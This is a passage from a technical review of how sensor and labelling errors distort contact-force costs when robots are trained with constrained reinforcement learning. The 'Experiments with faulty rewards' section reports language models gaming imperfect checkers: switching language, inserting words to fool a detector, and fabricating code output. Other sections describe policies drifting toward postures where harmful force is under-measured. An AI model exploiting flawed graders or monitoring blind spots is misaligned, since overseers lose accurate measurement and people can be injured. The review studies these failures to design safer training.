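When gentle contact is rewarded, failing to detect a contact can lower the robot's reward instead of raising it. In *ContactRL*, the safety reward is zero when there is no contact. If the robot missed a 5 N touch, it would therefore lose a reward of 45, before weighting, while if it missed an 80 N press, it would avoid a penalty of 30. Mulkana and colleagues trained in a simulator, which registers every contact, but training on a real robot with unreliable contact detection would introduce both errors.

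### The wrong body region

Region errors change the limit instead of the force. Let $Q_{bk}$ be the probability that the program assigns region $k$ to a contact on region $b$, and let $c(F,k)$ be the cost of a force $F$ under the limit for region $k$. If the force is exact, the expected measured cost is

$$E[\hat c \mid F, b] = \sum_k Q_{bk}\, c(F,k).$$

The probabilities $Q_{bk}$ form a confusion matrix, with one row for each true region and one column for each assigned region. Each row sums to one.

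Consider ten sustained presses of 120 N, one on the face and nine on the chest. Under DGUV's limits of 65 N for the face and 140 N for the chest, the press on the face has a hinge cost of 55 N and each press on the chest has a hinge cost of zero. Suppose the program labels 20 percent of face contacts as chest and 5 percent of chest contacts as face.

| True region | Number of contacts | True cost of each (N) | Expected measured cost of each (N) | Expected measured total (N) |
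|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 | 55 | 0.80 × 55 = 44 | 44 |
| Chest | 9 | 0 | 0.05 × 55 = 2.75 | 24.75 |
| Both | 10 | | | 68.75 |

The measured total cost is 25 percent too high, even though the measured cost of the face contact is 20 percent too low. More than a third of the measured total comes from acceptable presses on the chest, so a designer who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the cost is cautious.

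Whether the labelling program overestimates or underestimates the total depends on what the policy does. If five presses land on the face and five on the chest, the true total is 275 N and the expected measured total is 234 N. The program underestimates the total here, although it overestimated it in the earlier example with the same error rates.

Force and region errors can also offset each other in the expected total. If the force sensor in the original example reads 10 percent too low, each press registers as 108 N and has a cost of 43 N under the face limit. The expected total is then 53.75 N, close to the true total of 55 N. But the expected cost of the face contact is 34.4 N, 37 percent below its true cost. An accurate total therefore doesn't show that the program penalizes face contacts correctly.

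Confusing the face with the chest changes the hinge cost by at most the difference between their force limits, which is 75 N for sustained contact and 215 N for transient contact. It changes an indicator cost only if the force lies between the two limits. The 530 N blow to the face would count as a violation under either label, but if the robot pressed on a face with 120 N and the program labelled it as chest, the indicator cost would be zero despite the violation.

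### Inverting the confusion matrix

If the confusion matrix is known, the program can choose costs that are correct on average despite wrong labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) develops this correction for learners that observe a randomly altered reward. It uses a matrix that gives the probability of observing each reward value for each true one. For contact costs, the region confusion matrix can be used instead.

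The program looks for a corrected cost $x_k$ for each label $k$, such that the average over labels equals the true cost for every region:

$$\sum_k Q_{bk}\,x_k = c(F,b) \quad \text{for every } b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = Q^{-1}c.$$

For the 120 N press, this gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} x_{\text{face}} \\ x_{\text{chest}} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.80 & 0.20 \\ 0.05 & 0.95 \end{bmatrix}^{-1} \begin{bmatrix} 55 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} \approx \begin{bmatrix} 69.67 \\ -3.67 \end{bmatrix}.$$

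A press labeled "face" now has a cost of 69.67 N, and one labeled "chest" has a cost of −3.67 N. For a press on the face, the average cost is $0.80 \times 69.67 - 0.20 \times 3.67 = 55$ N. For a press on the chest, it is $0.05 \times 69.67 - 0.95 \times 3.67 = 0$. The expected cost is correct for both regions, so the expected total is also correct for any mixture of contacts. The program repeats the calculation for each measured force, using the same matrix.

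The correction makes individual costs noisier. Wang and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to learn a good policy grows at most in proportion to $1/\det(Q)^2$. For two regions, the determinant is one minus the sum of the two error rates, here 0.75, so the bound is about 1.8 times as high as with perfect labels. They tested the correction on simulated control tasks and Atari games with artificial noise. With matrices estimated during training, the correction raised a standard algorithm's average scores on five games by 85 percent at a noise level of 0.1 and by 81 percent at 0.3.

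The correction needs the negative costs. Some constrained learning programs are written for nonnegative costs, so a designer might replace the credit of 3.67 N with zero. Each press on the chest would then have an expected cost of 3.5 N, and the total for the ten contacts would be 87 N, which is further from the true 55 N than the total without any correction.

Another approach is to keep the uncertainty about the label. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks whose reward depends on a sequence of events, such as fetching coffee and then reaching an office. Its program calculates the probability of each event from noisy sensor outputs. The program learned about as well as programs with hand-written descriptions of the task's reward.

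For a contact cost, the equivalent is to weight each region's cost by its probability. This gives the right total if the probabilities are accurate, but it spreads the cost differently. In the example, only 64 percent of contacts labeled "face" are on the face, so each would cost 35.2 N, while a contact labeled "chest" would cost 1.3 N. The expected total is exactly 55 N, but only 28 N of it comes from the press on the face, and the rest comes from the harmless presses on the chest. More detailed pose information would narrow this gap. When only the label is available, inverting the matrix is better at giving each region its proper cost.

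### When the correction fails

The correction needs accurate error rates. Wang and colleagues estimate them by observing the reward for the same state and action repeatedly and treating the most common value as the truth. Their method requires the true reward to be the same each time, but a robot rarely repeats a contact exactly. Repetition also does not reveal systematic errors. If a misaligned camera labels most presses on someone's chin as chest, the most common label will be wrong.

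A designer can instead measure the error rates on contacts whose region is known. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many examples this takes for a related correction, used when an imperfect automatic grader rewards a language model. With the error rates from the face and chest example, its worst-case bound requires about 1,560 contacts on each region to be 95 percent sure that the scale of the correction is within 10 percent of its correct value. A standard normal approximation suggests that about 140 per region would be enough.

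More regions make the task harder. DGUV's table has 12 body regions, so a full confusion matrix has 132 independent error rates. If the cost depends only on force, regions with the same limits can share a row and a column. The 12 regions have nine different quasi-static force limits, so sustained contact requires only 72 rates.

The effect of a wrong estimate depends on which error rate is wrong. If the designer assumes that the program mislabels 10 percent of face contacts instead of the true 20 percent, the corrected cost of the face contact averages 48.5 N instead of 55 N, while chest contacts still average zero. If the designer underestimates the rate for chest contacts, at 2 percent instead of 5 percent, the face contact has the right average cost, but each chest contact averages 2.1 N and the total rises to 74 N. In the language-model setting, El Mansouri and colleagues find that wrong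 rates only rescale the learning signal, because their algorithm subtracts the average reward, which removes any constant error. A safety budget compares the total cost with a fixed number, so a constant error for each contact does not cancel out.

Error rates may also depend on more than the true region. Suppose the robot blocks the camera in a third of face contacts, and the 20 percent error rate for the face is an average of 5 percent in clear views and 50 percent in blocked ones. The corrected cost of a 120 N press on the face averages 55 N over all views, but it is 66 N in clear views and 33 N in blocked ones. If a new policy blocks the camera in a larger share of contacts, the average falls below 55 N, even though the designer measured the original matrix perfectly.

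Research on language models has the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. The usual corrections assume that an error depends only on whether the answer is right. In one study, the wrong labels depended on the model's own mistakes, and a correction failed even when it used the true error rates. In another, a grader correctly rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the learner's own outputs at the start and end of training. For a robot, this would mean testing the labelling program on the contacts that the current policy makes, including those that block the camera.

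Using separate matrices for different conditions can help. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) measured a grader's error rates separately on three operating systems and trained a separate model for each. Corrected rewards produced higher success rates than raw rewards on all three benchmarks. Sumyk and Kosovan caution that the error rates may change as the agent improves. A robot could similarly use one matrix for clear views and another for blocked ones, if it can recognize when its view is blocked.

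The correction works poorly when the labels contain almost no information. Suppose the program mislabels 45 percent of contacts on each region. The determinant is then 0.1, and the corrected costs of the 120 N press are 302.5 N for the label "face" and −247.5 N for the label "chest". These costs are right on average, but nearly half of the presses on the face would receive the large negative cost, and the bound on the number of samples would be 100 times higher than with perfect labels. At 50 percent, the determinant is zero and the matrix has no inverse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of noisy rewards for language models, recommends estimating the determinant early in training, because the reward is uninformative when it is zero and misleading when it is negative. For noisy cases, Wang and colleagues suggest a weighted average of the raw and corrected values, which is less noisy but somewhat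 biased.

The same method can correct force errors if the designer divides the force range into intervals and treats each as a separate value. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) uses such a matrix for continuous rewards and notes that the errors the matrix describes can change which policy is best. Narrower intervals are more precise but need more data. Dividing a 600 N range into 20 N intervals produces a matrix with 900 entries.

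Saturation makes this matrix impossible to invert. If a sensor saturates at 250 N, blows of 300 N and 400 N produce the same reading, so their rows are identical and the determinant is zero. A dead zone causes the same problem for light touches. The correction can undo random mix-ups between values, but it can't separate forces that always produce the same reading.

### The direction of each error

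The table assumes that each error occurs alone and that the program does not correct for it. "Too low" and "too high" mean that the expected measured cost is below or above the true cost.

| Error | Linear cost | Hinge cost | Indicator cost | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-mean noise | Correct | Too high, by at most 0.4σ | Too high below the limit, too low above it | Matters mainly within 2σ of the limit |
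| Highest of many noisy readings | Too high | Too high | Too high below the limit | Grows with the number of readings; strongest for sustained presses |
| Gain below one | Too low | Too low | Too low for forces just above the limit | Hinge cost loses a larger share than the force does |
| Detection threshold below the limit | Too low | Correct | Correct | Readings above the threshold pass unchanged |
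| Detection threshold above the limit | Too low | Too low | Too low | Forces between the limit and the threshold |
| Saturation below the limit | Too low | Always zero | Always zero | More data cannot correct it |
| Saturation above the limit | Too low | Too low | Correct | Forces above the saturation point |
| Missed contact | Too low | Too low | Too low | Hinge and indicator costs change only if the contact was a violation |
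| Sensitive region labelled as a tougher one | Correct | Too low | Too low | Force above the stricter limit; for the indicator cost, only between the two limits |
| Tougher region labelled as a sensitive one | Correct | Too high | Too high | Same as in the row above |

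## What training does with a mismeasured cost

A sensor error changes the expected cost of a given contact, but training also changes which contacts the policy makes. A learner with a cost budget can incur more cost as long as the measured cost stays within the budget, and over many updates it moves toward behavior with a low measured cost. An error that looks small on a fixed set of contacts can therefore grow during training.

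### A larger budget than the designer set

Let $g$ now be the ratio of a policy's expected measured cost to its expected true cost. The algorithm applies the budget $d$ to the measured cost, so it enforces

$$g\,J_C(\pi) \le d, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad J_C(\pi) \le \frac{d}{g}.$$

For a linear cost, $g$ is 0.61 when a momentum observer with a gain of 50 per second measures the blow to the chest, so the true cost can reach $1.64d$. Suppose the designer sets a budget of 100 N per episode and this blow is the only contact. The policy could deliver the blow in 25 percent of episodes if the force were measured exactly, but in 41 percent with the observer's estimate of 245 N.

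If the measured cost is too low by a constant amount $b$, the true cost can exceed the budget $d$ by as much as $b$. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) describes the opposite case, in which a program infers costs from feedback on whole segments of behavior and tends to overestimate them, which can make the resulting policies too cautious. Adding the bias to the budget would correct this, but the bias is unknown in advance, so the paper adds a constant chosen by rule of thumb.

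With a hinge cost, a low force reading also raises the force at which the penalty begins. For a reading at 61 percent of the true force,

$$\max(0,\; 0.61F - L) = 0.61\,\max\!\left(0,\; F - \frac{L}{0.61}\right).$$

The learner therefore trains with a chest limit of 459 N instead of 280 N, and is penalized for only 61 percent of any force above 459 N. In the spring model, the 4 kg arm reaches 280 N at 0.93 m/s and 459 N at 1.52 m/s. The duration of the impact doesn't depend on speed, so the observer captures 61 percent of the force in both cases. A policy could strike someone's chest at 1.5 m/s in every episode and still have a measured cost of zero.

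It will do so only if harder contact earns more reward, for example because a faster arm finishes sooner. Two robot studies suggest that this is common. In *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy rolls a patient's body onto its side. When the researchers removed the force penalty and retrained, the policy earned more of the remaining reward by using far more force. In *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026), a robot inserts parts under a force limit that the policy receives as an input. The policy adjusts how hard it advances when the limit changes, and uses the force that the limit permits. A sensor that reads low raises the limit that training enforces, even though the input stays the same.

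### Why the multiplier doesn't notice

Many constrained learners adjust the penalty multiplier $\lambda$ after each batch of episodes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big).$$

Here $\hat J_C$ is the average measured cost and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the budget is 25 N and the policy's true cost is 35 N. If $g$ is 0.61, the measured cost is about 21 N, which is below the budget, so the multiplier falls and the policy can become rougher. The multiplier stops falling when the measured cost reaches 25 N, which corresponds to a true cost of 41 N. The designer would conclude from the training curves that the constraint works.

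PID Lagrangian, a common and more responsive variant, sets the multiplier from the current excess over the budget, the accumulated past excess and the rate at which the cost is rising. This reduces overshoot and oscillation, but it does not correct for errors in the measured cost either, because all three terms are calculated from that cost.

Giving the multiplier the true cost may not help either. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves this using a one-step problem with two actions. The safe action has zero reward and zero cost, the unsafe action has a reward of one and a cost of one, and the budget is zero. The policy learns from a cost model whose training data never included the unsafe event and which predicts zero cost for both actions. The multiplier receives the true cost, so it grows without limit. But the policy's penalty is the multiplier times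 the predicted cost, which stays at zero, so the policy keeps choosing the unsafe action.

The same would happen to a robot whose skin saturates below the contact limit. A designer could measure the true average cost with an external force gauge and use it to update $\lambda$, but the hinge cost of each contact would still be zero, so the policy could not learn which contacts to avoid.

### A fixed penalty weight

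Some programs keep the multiplier constant. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) does this for a simulated cleaning agent, which pays a fixed penalty for covering up dirt or for still carrying it at the end of an episode. With a fixed weight $w$, the learner maximizes

$$J_R - w\,\hat J_C = J_R - w\,g\,J_C.$$

A low reading therefore weakens the penalty. Suppose a fast swing earns 100 extra points of reward but hits someone's chest with 120 N of excess force, and the penalty is one point per newton. With exact measurements, the swing loses 20 points, so training discourages it. If the measured cost is 61 percent of the true cost, the penalty falls to about 73 points and the swing gains 27, so training rewards the policy each time it hits the person.

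If the designer knows $g$ and it is the same for all contacts, dividing the weight by $g$ corrects the objective exactly. In the example, a weight of 1.64 restores the penalty of 120 points. Multiplying an adaptive $\lambda$ by 1.64 would have only a brief effect, because the measured cost would drop below the budget and the update would lower $\lambda$ again. For a constrained learner, the designer has to correct the measured cost or the budget instead.

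Sumyk and Kosovan similarly rescale the noisy grades of their computer-use agents. On average, this raised success rates by 5.1 percentage points more than the raw grades did.

For a robot, $g$ usually differs between contacts. With a linear cost and an observer gain of 50 per second, it is about 0.25 for a 10 ms impact, 0.61 for the blow to the chest and nearly 1 for a long press. A single correction based on the blow to the chest would still leave the cost of short impacts too low, and would make the cost of long presses too high.

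### Errors that survive averaging

The learner can exploit differences in $g$. Noise that is independent from one contact to the next mostly averages out. If the error in each episode's cost has a standard deviation of 5 N, the error in the average over 100 episodes has a standard deviation of 0.5 N. Errors tied to a posture or viewpoint remain. For example, if the robot's forearm hides the person's face whenever it reaches from the left, another 100 episodes from the left will contain the same error.

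Mislabeling face contacts can let a policy press on faces more often than the budget should allow. In the earlier example, a 120 N press on the face has a true hinge cost of 55 N. The program labels it a chest contact 5 percent of the time in clear views and 50 percent of the time in blocked ones, so the expected measured costs are 52 N and 27.5 N. With a budget of 25 N per episode and exact labels, the policy could press on a face in 45 percent of episodes. The measured cost allows 48 percent in clear views and 91 percent in blocked ones.

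Training makes actions more likely when their reward minus penalty is high. Pressing from the left has a lower penalty, so the policy shifts toward it even without information about the camera. As the policy presses from the left more often, the average $g$ falls from 0.95 toward 0.5. A ratio measured on the early policy would therefore be too high for the later one.

Errors don't have to be low on average for this to happen. Suppose a robot can complete a task in ten postures, each with the same true cost $c$. The measured cost of posture $i$ is $c + e_i$, where the persistent errors $e_i$ are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A learner that picks the lowest reading will tend to pick a posture with a negative error. For $N$ options,

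$$E\Big[\min_i\,(c + e_i)\Big] = c - m_N\,\sigma,$$

where $m_N$ depends only on the number of options.

| Number of options | Average amount by which the lowest reading is too low |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

If ten postures each have a true cost of 30 N and their readings have persistent errors of 5 N, the lowest reading averages 22.3 N. All ten exceed a budget of 25 N, but there is an 82 percent chance that at least one appears to satisfy it.

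*Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing this effect as the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality for a program that chooses the decision with the lowest estimated cost. The winner's curse in auctions has the same cause, because the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the value most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions in which the winning bid for a jar worth 8 dollars averaged 10.01 dollars. It also cites a separate finding that groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four earned part of the predicted profit. This fits the growth of $m_N$ with $N$.

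The formula assumes that the options differ only in their errors. If their true costs also vary, independently of the errors and with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the learner selects partly for low true cost, and the chosen reading is too low by $1.09\sigma$ on average for ten options. A real policy can choose from a continuous range of movements, but neighbouring postures share much of their error, so the effective number of options is smaller than it seems. Gradual training also finds only the blind spots it can reach through small improvements.

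A policy learns to avoid postures whose cost is overestimated, which may slow its task, and keeps returning to postures whose cost is underestimated. The final policy can therefore be penalized too little even if the errors average to zero across postures.

### Experiments with faulty rewards

The most controlled tests of this effect use language models. A model answers questions, and a checking program rewards the answers it marks correct. Rewarding a wrong answer (a false positive) corresponds to penalizing a harmful contact too little, and rejecting a correct answer (a false negative) corresponds to penalizing a contact too much.

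In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums of decimal numbers and added errors to an otherwise exact checker. With exact rewards, accuracy rose from roughly 20 to 90 percent. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. The models learned to avoid systematic false negatives. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector.

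Systematic false positives did lasting damage. One checker accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. Within about 50 training steps it was accepting almost every wrong answer, and accuracy stopped improving. A contact cost that ignores moderate violations could have a similar effect, because training would not push a policy to become gentler once its contacts fell in the ignored range.

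Another checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The effect on accuracy depended on what else the model did when it used the word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly sound calculations, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent, according to the review by Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and made up the code's output, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent after training with exact rewards.

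Egashira and colleagues then varied the trigger phrase. Among phrases that accompanied worse answers, those the model already used often led to collapse, while rare ones became rarer and did no harm. This suggests that a robot's most dangerous blind spots are those its early policy already reaches often, such as the region behind its own forearm.

The initial error rate was a poor predictor of final accuracy. When the researchers restricted the near-miss checker to answers on one side of the correct value, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the model's final accuracy was lower. They suggest that the one-sided errors steadily pushed the model toward overestimating or underestimating.

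*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports similar results for models that grade their own answers. At the same overall noise level, errors that depended on the model's behavior did much more harm than independent errors, and rewards that were too high did more harm than rewards that were too low. Correcting some of the false positives improved the results more than correcting all of the false negatives.

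*Rate or Fate?* predicts that purely random errors change only the speed of learning, as long as the two error rates add up to less than one. If they add up to 0.5, training takes about twice as many steps. Experiments support this only in part. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics test with rewards flipped for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent without noise. In the same study, a different model collapsed with 30 percent flipped.

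These experiments show that training can amplify a small systematic error, but the size of the effect on a robot could be very different. The experiments use rewards of zero or one and have no separate cost budget. A language model can also simply output a trigger word, whereas a robot has to move into a blind spot and still finish its task.

### Cost critics that read low with perfect sensors

Selection can also bias cost estimates downward within the learning algorithm. A cost critic is an approximation fitted to limited data, so its predictions contain errors. When the policy exceeds its cost budget, training favors actions with a low predicted cost, including those whose cost the critic underestimates.

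In the simplest version, the critic learns from the action with the lowest predicted cost in the next state $s'$. If the predictions $Q_C(s',a)$ have zero-mean errors $\varepsilon_a$,

$$E\Big[\min_a\,\big(Q_C(s',a) + \varepsilon_a\big)\Big] \le \min_a Q_C(s',a).$$

Suppose ten actions all have a future cost of 12 N, and the critic's errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 N. The lowest of the ten predictions then averages 7.4 N. The critic uses this value to train its prediction for the previous step, so the error spreads backward through the episode.

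*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports such errors in two widely used methods, PID Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO). CPO keeps each policy change small so that it can predict the effect on the cost. For various states, the paper compares the critic's prediction with the average cumulative cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. Both methods' critics predicted too low a cost throughout training in several simulated environments. The simulator supplied exact costs, so this bias came from function approximation, not sensors.

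Their remedy, MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), stores states in which the agent recently incurred a cost. It then calculates an additional cost $c^I$ for each new state, based on its similarity to the ten nearest states in memory. The critic trains toward

$$c + \beta c^I + \gamma\,Q_C(s',a'),$$

where $c$ is the ordinary cost, $a'$ is the next action and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below one. The weight $\beta$ rises when the critic's predictions are lower than the costs in sampled episodes and falls when they are higher. It also shrinks over time, so that the critic can converge to the ordinary cost.

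The experiments compared MICE with other methods on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, each with a budget of 25. Every method ran six times for 10 million steps. MICE reduced violations in the navigation tasks and avoided them throughout training in the running tasks, with rewards similar to or better than those of the other methods. Its critic's bias was close to zero. Raising every cost estimate by a constant worked less well than using MICE's memory to raise those near known dangers. It lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 caused more violations than a constant of 3.

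MICE corrects the critic toward the costs it receives. If a momentum observer records the 400 N blow as 245 N, the hinge cost is zero, so MICE doesn't store the state. The sampled episodes used to set $\beta$ contain the same zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real costs may be noisy, and suggest storing states according to their expected cumulative cost. This would dampen isolated outliers and help with random noise, but it wouldn't correct for a sensor that always reads low.

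Sensor and critic errors can also compound. Suppose the measured cost is 61 percent of the true cost, and the algorithm compares the budget with a critic's prediction that is 20 percent below the measured cost. The prediction is then about 49 percent of the true cost, so the true cost could reach about twice the budget.

### Force signals in current systems

Many robots learn in a simulator, which supplies the contact force directly, so sensor error doesn't affect their training. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025) gives a simulated arm a force-torque sensor whose reading affects the reward once it passes 50 N. Without force feedback, the arm sometimes learned to push a block to its target with excessive force.

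Mulkana and colleagues also trained ContactRL, their system for taking small objects from a person's palm, on simulated force. The simulator represents the palm as a 0.5 kg flat plate. They compared several reward designs over 1,000 simulated episodes and counted a violation whenever the force exceeded 50 N. A policy rewarded only for reaching the object violated the limit in 52 percent of episodes. Adding a force term reduced this to 13 percent. The final design, which doubled the weight of the force term and added terms for smooth motion and for slowing down near the hand, reduced it to 0.2 percent.

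The researchers also trained two constrained learners, CPO and SAC-Lagrangian, which combines an adaptive multiplier with another standard algorithm.

| Method | Successful handovers | Violation rate | Mean force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL, final design | 87.2% | 0.20% | 9.9 |
| CPO | 33.3% | 2.41% | 6.1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.6% | 0.20% | 14.8 |

CPO has the lowest mean force but the highest violation rate, so a few of its contacts are very hard despite the low average. The violation rates are approximate, because the paper also reports a single violation in 1,000 episodes for ContactRL, which would be 0.1 percent.

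Simulated forces also have errors. ContactRL's simulator treats objects as rigid and appears to take 60 steps per second. If a rigid collision ends within one step and the objects don't rebound, the simulator calculates the force as the impulse divided by the step length. For the blow to the chest, this gives 290 N at 60 steps per second and 1,160 N at 240, whereas the spring model gives 400 N. The simulated peak can therefore depend more on the step length than on human tissue. The simulated force of a steady press is the same at any step length.

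Mulkana and colleagues then tested the policy on a real UR3e arm. Twelve people each took part in 30 handovers, with five objects in two positions and three attempts at each combination, for a total of 360. The arm's own wrist sensor recorded the force 250 times per second. All readings were below 10 N, and 95 percent of the trials stayed under 7 N.

Universal Robots, the arm's manufacturer, gives this sensor a force range of 30 N and an accuracy of 3.5 N, and its 2023 data sheet has the same figures. Readings below 10 N are well inside that range, so saturation probably doesn't explain the low forces. Short peaks between readings and the gripper's inertia could have hidden some force, but the readings would have to be too low by a factor of five to hide a violation. The sensor is much less suitable for training against the 50 N limit, because any force large enough to incur a penalty would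 be outside its stated range.

The trials also tested a separate safety program alongside the learned policy. This program limited the arm's kinetic energy to 0.30 J, which corresponds to a speed of 0.8 m/s for the 0.93 kg mass that the researchers assumed. In the spring model, an arm of that mass and speed would still exert about 130 N on a free hand, so the low forces probably resulted more from slow approaches than from the energy limit. Neither the policy nor the safety program learned from the real sensor, so the trials provide little evidence about training with sensor errors.

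*GentleHumanoid* avoids simulated contact forces for a different reason. The paper describes them as often noisy, uncoordinated between joints, and available only when a collision happens to occur during training. Its program instead attaches imaginary springs to the robot's shoulders, elbows and hands. The force on each is

$$f = K\,(x_{\text{anchor}} - x),$$

where $x$ is the position of that part of the robot and $K$ is a random stiffness. When the robot presses against something, the anchor stays at the point of first contact. When a person pushes or pulls the robot, the anchor comes from a recorded human posture. Most of the resulting forces are between 0 and 25 N.

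Because of the 10 N tolerance, the explicit penalty starts at 25 N when the force threshold is at its highest, and few of the modeled forces would reach 25 N. The policy also learns to follow a reference motion whose driving force the program caps at the threshold, and following this motion is probably the main reason forces stay low. On the real robot, the policy receives joint positions, body orientation and the chosen threshold, but no force measurement.

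The researchers checked the results with separate instruments. Moving the arm of a standing Unitree G1 humanoid with a handheld force gauge took a peak force of 51 N for a policy trained to resist strong pushes and 25 N for one trained without pushes. The *GentleHumanoid* policy yielded to much smaller forces, close to its threshold. The robot also hugged a mannequin wearing a pad with 40 pressure-sensing taxels, and the robot's forces stayed bounded even when the mannequin was out of position.

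In real-world tests, forces occasionally exceeded the threshold by 1 to 3 N, which the paper attributes to differences between the simulator and the real robot. The springs also leave out friction and the way tissue deforms over time. An overshoot of 3 N is harmless in a hug with a 10 N threshold, but these tests involved slow contact, so they don't show how large the error would be for a fast blow.

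### Missing tests with contact sensors

No published experiment appears to have trained a policy on a contact cost with realistic sensor errors and then measured the true forces. The closest robot study is *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration* (2026), in which a robot hand earns reward for reproducing the contacts in a human demonstration. The researchers added noise to the demonstrations. Errors in the hand's pose lowered performance gradually, and adding errors in the contact positions and surface directions lowered it further. At very high noise, a simpler reward for a stable grasp could work better than the detailed contact reward. The experiment measured task success but not whether the hand pressed too hard.

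Noise in a constraint can also make a robot more cautious. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a planner that steers around a forbidden area by comparing many candidate paths. The planner reached the goal safely when it had exact distances to the area, but stopped short when the distances were noisy because it treated safe places as dangerous. One likely reason is that a path must appear safe at every point, so each noisy reading adds another chance of a false alarm. However, the planner cut through the forbidden area when its model of the robot's speed was wrong.

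This result is compatible with the optimizer's curse because the effect depends on the type of error. Independent noise at many points on a path tends to make the path's estimated cost too high, just as the highest of many noisy force readings tends to be too high. A persistent error that makes one route look safe would have the opposite effect, but the planning study didn't include that kind of error.

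Methods for robust constrained learning mostly address problems other than a mismeasured cost. *TCRL* (2026), for example, trains a network to predict the highest cumulative cost an attacker could cause by altering the policy's observations within set bounds. The policy must keep this worst-case cost within the budget. This protects against wrong inputs to the policy, whereas a faulty contact sensor changes the cost from which the policy learns.

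The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run in a simulator. Researchers could train the same policy with exact forces, with fresh random noise added, and with errors that depend on posture or viewpoint, then compare the true forces that the final policies produce. If both kinds of error had the same average size, the comparison would show how much of the harm comes from training that favors behavior whose force is underestimated.

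## Safety margins, reference measurements and speed-based costs

A designer can keep measurement errors from causing excess force by adding a safety margin to the measured force before penalizing it, measuring the sensors' errors with a reference instrument, or penalizing the robot's speed before contact. These methods slow the robot, require more testing, or do both.

### Adding a margin to the force

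Suppose the robot's reading is $\hat F = gF + \varepsilon$, where $F$ is the true peak force, $g$ is the gain, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain differs between contacts, but the designer knows that it never falls below $g_{\min}$. An upper estimate of the force is then

$$F_{\text{up}} = \frac{\hat F + z\sigma}{g_{\min}}.$$

With $z = 1.64$, the estimate falls below the true force in at most 5 percent of contacts.

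A momentum observer with a gain of 50 per second estimates the 400 N blow to the chest as 245 N, or 61 percent of the true force. With $g_{\min} = 0.61$ and 10 N of noise, the upper estimate is 428 N and the hinge cost is 148 N, somewhat above the true cost of 120 N. The program has to add the margin before it subtracts the limit, because the raw reading is below the limit and so has a hinge cost of zero, which no multiplier can raise. A margin does not help with contacts that the robot misses completely.

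The same margin is far too large for a slow press, because the observer's filter removes almost none of its force. Any reading above 69 N would incur a cost, although the chest's limit for sustained contact is 140 N. The designer can avoid much of this excess by applying the full margin only to contacts that end within a tenth of a second. Covering 10 ms impacts as well would require $g_{\min} = 0.25$. Even without the allowance for noise, any strike to the chest faster than 0.38 m/s would then incur a cost, although the true limit allows 0.93 m/s.

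### Charging for the strictest plausible region

When the body region is uncertain, the program can apply the strictest limit of any region the robot may have touched. For example, suppose the robot presses near the top of the chest with a sustained force of 160 N, and the pose estimate is 60 percent chest, 30 percent neck and 10 percent face. The limits are 140 N for the chest, 150 N for the neck and 65 N for the face, so the hinge costs are 20, 10 and 95 N. The table compares three rules.

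| Rule | Cost charged (N) | Error if chest (N) | Error if neck (N) | Error if face (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely region | 20 | 0 | +10 | −75 |
| Expected cost | 24.5 | +4.5 | +14.5 | −70.5 |
| Strictest region | 95 | +75 | +85 | 0 |

The expected cost is right on average if the probabilities are accurate. With a budget of 25 N per episode, the policy can make this press in every episode, but one press in ten lands on a face and exceeds the force limit by 95 N. If the cost is based on the strictest limit instead, the policy can make the press in only 26 percent of episodes, and the cost is at least 75 N too high in nine cases out of ten.

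A cutoff makes the rule less severe. If the program ignores regions with a probability below 5 percent, a press near the middle of the chest no longer counts as a possible press on the face. But up to 5 percent of the contacts just below the cutoff are still on the face, and their cost is 75 N too low. Training may also steer the policy toward such contacts, because the cost drops from 95 to 20 N at the cutoff. The designer has to check the probabilities on contacts that the trained policy makes.

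### Instruments that stand in for a person

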